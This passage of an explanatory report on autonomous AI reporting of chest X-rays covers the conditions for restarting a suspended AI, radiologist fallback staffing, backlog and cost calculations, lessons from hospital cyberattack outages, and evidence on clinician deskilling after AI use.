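Staff first have to decide which reports to check again. If the control chart showed the fault on its first day, radiologists need to re-read at most 100 reports, which would take a little over three hours. If an audit took 40 days to find the first miss, about 4,000 reports are in doubt, and re-reading them would take 133 hours. Radiologists could start with patients whose doctors have since requested another test, and with X-rays that a second AI product flags as abnormal.

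The AI should regain permission only when the hospital has met these conditions:

- Staff have found the cause and corrected it, or have shown that the signal came from faulty data or a harmless change in the patients.
- Radiologists have finished re-reading the reports in doubt, and the hospital has contacted the patients whose care should change.
- The AI has passed a test on X-rays that experts have already read, including the ones it missed.
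- The clinical lead and someone outside the radiology department have both signed, as they would to loosen any other limit.

*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a version of the third condition. Researchers used an external quality assurance scheme to compare two versions of one AI product with a broad group of human readers. A fixed set of test cases makes versions easy to compare, but it can't show how the AI will handle images from scanners newer than the set.

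The remaining steps depend on the cause. If the cause was a renamed scan type and staff have restored the old name, the AI can run silently for a few days and restart when its results are back within the limits. If the remedy is a new operating point or software version, the hospital has to repeat the silent trial. A new X-ray machine may have to stay out of the autonomous pathway for months, because a single machine supplies few X-rays for a silent trial.

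If nobody can explain a jump in the share of images the AI labels normal, the hospital could keep the AI silent for a month and audit a larger sample before restarting. An unexplained rise in misses is more serious, and the hospital should then treat the AI as a new product that has not yet passed its trial.

The monitoring software may stop the AI automatically but should never restart it, because if a fault came and went, the software would turn the AI back on between failures. If staff want to widen a limit after several false alarms, the change needs the same two signatures because it loosens control over the AI. The hospital should first test the wider limit on stored data with known faults to see how much later the alarm would come.

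## Can people take over when the system stops?

The AI reports 100 of the example hospital's 250 daily chest X-rays as normal, so the hospital has cut its radiologists' hours to what the other 150 require. If a monitoring signal suspends the AI, the radiologists have to read all 250 again from that day. The hospital can keep enough radiologists in reserve for this, but that uses up much of the time the AI saves.

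### One X-ray, one afternoon or several weeks

The smallest handover is a single X-ray on which the AI abstains. It stays in the ordinary worklist with its original arrival time, so the patient doesn't lose a place in the queue. The 150 X-rays the radiologists normally read each day already include these cases. They can read 180 by working longer and postponing other tasks, so they can absorb 30 more abstentions than usual. A new image-processing setting that made every X-ray from a busy room look unfamiliar to the AI could cause more than 30 extra abstentions in a day.

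If the AI stops for an afternoon, about 50 X-rays that it would have reported stay in the worklist. The radiologists can clear them in less than two days by reading 30 extra a day. The hospital could instead leave outpatients' X-rays until the AI returns, provided it has set a limit, such as the end of the working day, after which a radiologist reads them. Without a limit, a fault that staff keep expecting to end soon could delay reports for a week.

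Other uses of AI need different arrangements. If triage software fails, the worklist returns to arrival order, with scans that doctors marked urgent at the top, and radiologists need to know that a missing flag no longer indicates lower urgency. If report-drafting software fails, radiologists dictate their reports. An AI agent may stop halfway through a task, for example after cancelling one appointment and before booking the next, so staff need a list of its unfinished work.

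### How fast unread X-rays pile up

During a suspension, 250 X-rays arrive each day and the radiologists read 180, so the backlog grows by 70 a day and reaches 700 after ten days. When the AI restarts, the radiologists again receive 150 a day. If they keep reading 180, the backlog shrinks by 30 a day and is cleared in about 23 days. A ten-day suspension therefore means about 33 days of extra work.

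This estimate assumes that every X-ray takes equally long to read. If normal ones took about 60% as long as the others, as in the PRAIM breast screening study, about 500 X-rays would be unread after ten days, and clearing them would take another ten days. A hospital should time its own radiologists before it relies on either estimate.

A long suspension is much harder to manage. If the remedy is a new software version, the silent trial takes 78 days. The backlog would reach 5,460 and take another six months to clear. Few radiologists could work a fifth more than usual for over eight months.

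The hospital will also need its fallback at times when the AI has no real fault. If the AI only just meets its tolerance, the ten-day checks after an audit miss and the false alarms from the charts would together send all 250 X-rays to the radiologists three or four times a year.

### What spare capacity costs

The table compares four arrangements, assuming that radiologists can always read 20% more than usual and that each X-ray takes two minutes.

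| Arrangement | Unread after 10 days | Days to clear after restart | Unread after 78 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for 150 a day | 700 | 23 | 5,460 | Overtime during and after a suspension |
| Staff for 180 a day | 340 | 5 | 2,652 | 1 hour of radiologists' time every day |
| Staff for 209 a day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 hours of radiologists' time every day |
| Staff for 150; an outside firm reads 70 a day from day 6 | 350 | 12 | 350 | Fees for 350 reports in 10 days, or 5,110 in 78 |

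To absorb a ten-day suspension without a backlog, the hospital has to keep enough radiologists to do about 59 of the 100 daily readings that the AI saves. While the AI is running, these radiologists could do audits or teaching that can wait for ten days. For a 78-day suspension, the hospital would need outside readers or enough staff to do all 250 daily readings without overtime.

Outsourcing is probably cheaper for short suspensions. With two ten-day suspensions a year, the hospital would send out 1,400 X-rays if the firm started on the first day, whereas the reserve of 59 readings a day adds up to about 21,500 a year. The reserve would be cheaper only if the firm charged more than about 15 times the hospital's own cost per reading. In a year that also included a 78-day suspension, the reserve would be cheaper if the firm charged more than about three times that cost.

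A hospital that plans to outsource image reading when the system stops may find that the firm has no radiologists to spare. Nash and colleagues report that UK hospitals already rely increasingly on outsourcing, and a faulty update could lead every hospital with the same product to call the same firms in the same week. The contract should therefore guarantee a set number of reports a day and a starting time, which will raise the price. The firm's radiologists also need access to patients' earlier images and the hospital's reporting system, and staff should test that access in advance.

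A hospital could also reduce its staff more slowly. In the first year, keeping enough radiologists to read all 250 X-rays would take about 1,200 hours of their time, all that the system would have saved that year. This would protect patients while the hospital learns how often the new system stops. It would also postpone staff cuts, which are hard to reverse because a hospital can't replace a radiologist within ten days.

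### The order of work at suspension

Once a signal or a member of staff has suspended the AI, the hospital should work in this order:

1. Stop new AI-only reports, including any that the AI has finished but the hospital has not yet sent, and save the logs and settings.
2. Return the waiting X-rays to the worklist.
3. Tell referring doctors which reports are in doubt, how long new ones will take and how to ask for an urgent reading.
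4. Decide how far back to re-read, and assign people to do it.
5. Contact patients whose care should change.

In the second step, radiologists should first read the X-rays that a doctor has marked as urgent, then those whose request mentions warning symptoms, and then the rest in order of arrival. If the hospital suspended the AI because it may be missing tumours, starting with the X-rays that the AI calls abnormal would leave those missed tumours until last. After a ten-day suspension, the last patient would then wait about 23 days for a report. If radiologists read in order of arrival, nobody would wait more than about four days, although patients with visible disease would also be delayed.

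How far back staff re-read depends on what they know about the fault. If it began with a new software version or a change to one machine, they can re-read the affected reports from that date on. If a CUSUM signalled, the last day its total was zero is a reasonable first estimate of when the change began.

If an audit found the misses and nobody knows when they began, radiologists can work backwards in blocks of 1,000 reports, each covering ten days. They can reasonably stop after two blocks in a row with fewer than three misses each, because at a rate of 5 misses per 1,000 that would happen less than 2% of the time.

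Re-reading the X-rays behind doubtful reports leaves radiologists less time for new ones. If 4,000 reports are in doubt and 700 new X-rays are unread, radiologists with time for 30 extra a day would need 157 days to read both. About one in ten new X-rays contains an important finding, compared with one in 200 of those with doubtful reports, so radiologists should generally read the new ones first. But a patient with a false normal report isn't waiting for a result and may not come back, so the hospital should assign some readers, perhaps from outside, to the old reports from the start.

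At that miss rate, re-reading 4,000 reports would find about 20 patients to telephone. It is less clear whether the hospital should write to patients before anyone has checked their X-rays. A letter would worry many people needlessly, but it could prompt someone with a persistent cough to go back to the doctor. If the re-reading will take more than a week or two, the case for writing is strong.

### What outages were like in practice

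The best accounts of fallback in radiology come from hospitals that lost their computers in cyberattacks. They are an imperfect guide to suspending an AI system, because those hospitals still had their radiologists. A hospital that suspends its AI may have too few, even though its computers still work.

A cyberattack took down the University of Vermont Medical Center's network in autumn 2020. Its radiology department had practised with an emergency backup system, but the attack infected that too, according to ACR Bulletin's *Recovery Mode* (2021). Radiologists read scans at the scanners and wrote reports by hand. The department didn't have enough pens, and many staff had never worked this way.

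Chamoff (2021), in *‘Not if, but when’*, reports that full radiology systems returned after 39 days. By then, radiologists had issued preliminary reports on about 10,000 examinations, all of which they had to review and finalise. This is the closest parallel to re-reading AI reports, and the rate of about 250 examinations a day is close to the example hospital's volume. The department's chair said the attack had caused no bad outcomes for its patients, but neither article describes a systematic check for missed findings.

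Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, an Israeli hospital, coped with a cyberattack in October 2021 partly by reducing its workload. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes how ambulances took patients elsewhere, senior doctors cut unnecessary tests, and staff photographed scans with their phones so that radiologists could assess them. In the eight weeks after the attack, the hospital did about 20% less outpatient imaging than in the same period of 2019.

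A hospital that suspends its AI could also reduce demand, for example by asking senior doctors to review routine requests. At the example hospital, cutting X-rays by 20%, to 200 a day, would slow the backlog's growth from 70 a day to 20. Some of the patients turned away would still need an X-ray later.

Recovery often took longer than the outage. After the attack on Ireland's public health service in May 2021, St James's Hospital in Dublin was without its image archive for six days. *Responding to a Ransomware Attack in Radiology*, by Sheehy, a radiologist at the hospital, reports that some sites then needed months to match every scan to an order and every order to a report. The health service also installed new security software overnight without testing it, which obstructed access to the archive for several weeks. A hurried repair to an AI system could cause a second outage in the same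 way.

*AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a guide for medical physicists by Siochi, Balter and colleagues (2025), describes similar work at a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network, where radiologists had to dictate their paper reports again. Suspending an AI should create less of this work because the reporting system still works. But a corrected report has to replace the AI's version everywhere, including in the family doctor's records.

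Such disruptions can harm patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, identified patients with stroke, cardiac arrest or major trauma as one of the two groups most at risk, because delays of minutes or hours can decide their outcome. The review lists kinds of harm but doesn't measure how often they occur. Its findings support reading emergency scans first when there are too few radiologists to read everything.

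### Do readers keep their skill?

The calculations so far assume that radiologists read as well after months of working with AI as they did before. The best-known evidence against this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. From late 2021, the doctors worked on some days with software that marked suspected growths on the screen, and on other days without it.

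The researchers compared examinations in the three months before AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

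A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

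These results conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error in the Norwegian study includes a fall to about 23% among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a long suspension, but a hospital also needs safe readings in the first week. An average over many later examinations could hide a brief dip.

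Neither study matches autonomous reporting, where radiologists no longer see the X-rays that the AI handles. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes what may be a closer parallel. A group of accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Direct evidence of skill loss in radiology is lacking. *Augmentation or erosion* treats the Polish result as a signal from one study and concludes that the size and duration of such effects remain unknown. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a Swedish case study, says that whether and how far radiologists lose skills still needs investigation. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no direct evidence of skill loss in ultrasound either.

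Nash and colleagues' worry about radiologists who see few normal X-rays is also untested. At the example hospital, the mix would change only modestly. When the AI removes 100 normal X-rays, the share with an important finding rises from 10% to 17%, and radiologists still see 125 a day without one. But the AI removes the clearest normal X-rays, and the effect would be greater in breast screening, where it might clear three-quarters of the examinations.

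After a suspension, radiologists used to the harder mix of X-rays might call too many harmless shadows abnormal and send patients for unnecessary CT scans. They might also spend longer on each X-ray, which would make the estimate of 180 a day too high.

### Drills, days without AI and normal X-rays for trainees

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Drills are still worthwhile because they test the staffing plan, whether or not they preserve skill. ACR Bulletin reports that the radiology department at one US hospital takes its systems down for brief periods to practise.

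Practising without AI is easier, because the images and the reporting system stay available. A one-day drill at the example hospital would add 100 readings, or a little over three hours of radiologists' time, and leave about 70 X-rays to clear over the next two or three days. Four drills a year would take about 13 hours. They would show whether radiologists can read 180 X-rays a day, whether doctors receive the warning and whether the outside firm can open the images. They would also expose outdated instructions. During one ransomware attack, a manager found a printed copy of the emergency procedures that was four years out of date, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Informatics Exec*.

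A one-day drill can't reproduce the fatigue of a ten-day suspension. The hospital could hold a longer drill before it reduces radiologists' hours, while a failure would still do little harm. Vermont's infected backup also shows that a well-rehearsed plan can still depend on the system that has failed. The hospital should therefore keep its list of doctors' and patients' telephone numbers outside its network.

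Regular work without AI is a less certain remedy. The Polish doctors already had AI-free days, and on those days they found fewer adenomas than they had before AI was introduced. If AI caused the decline, the AI-free days did not prevent it. For autonomous reporting, turning the system off one day a week would at least let radiologists see the full range of X-rays, but it would reduce the number of readings saved by a seventh.

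Nash and colleagues suggest mixing a few normal X-rays into the daily list. This takes less work, but adding 20 a day would lower the share of X-rays with an important finding only from 17% to 15%. The extra readings are still useful because they can double as the random audit.

Trainees have more to lose than experienced radiologists, because they still have to learn what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues propose teaching lists with selected normal cases, or letting trainees give a second report on X-rays that the AI has called normal. If every case on the list is normal, though, trainees will soon stop searching. Teachers should add X-rays on which the AI missed something, and trainees should write their own report before they see the AI's result. A trainee's second report can't replace the expert audit.

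A hospital can also measure skill directly. Before the AI goes live, each radiologist could read 200 old X-rays without AI, half of them with important findings, and repeat the test with a similar set every year. For a radiologist who detects 90% of the findings, chance alone could move the score by about eight percentage points between two tests, more than the fall in the Polish study. One person's results would therefore reveal only a large loss of skill, but combined results from a department, or from several hospitals with the same product, could show whether radiologists are getting worse at reading without AI.
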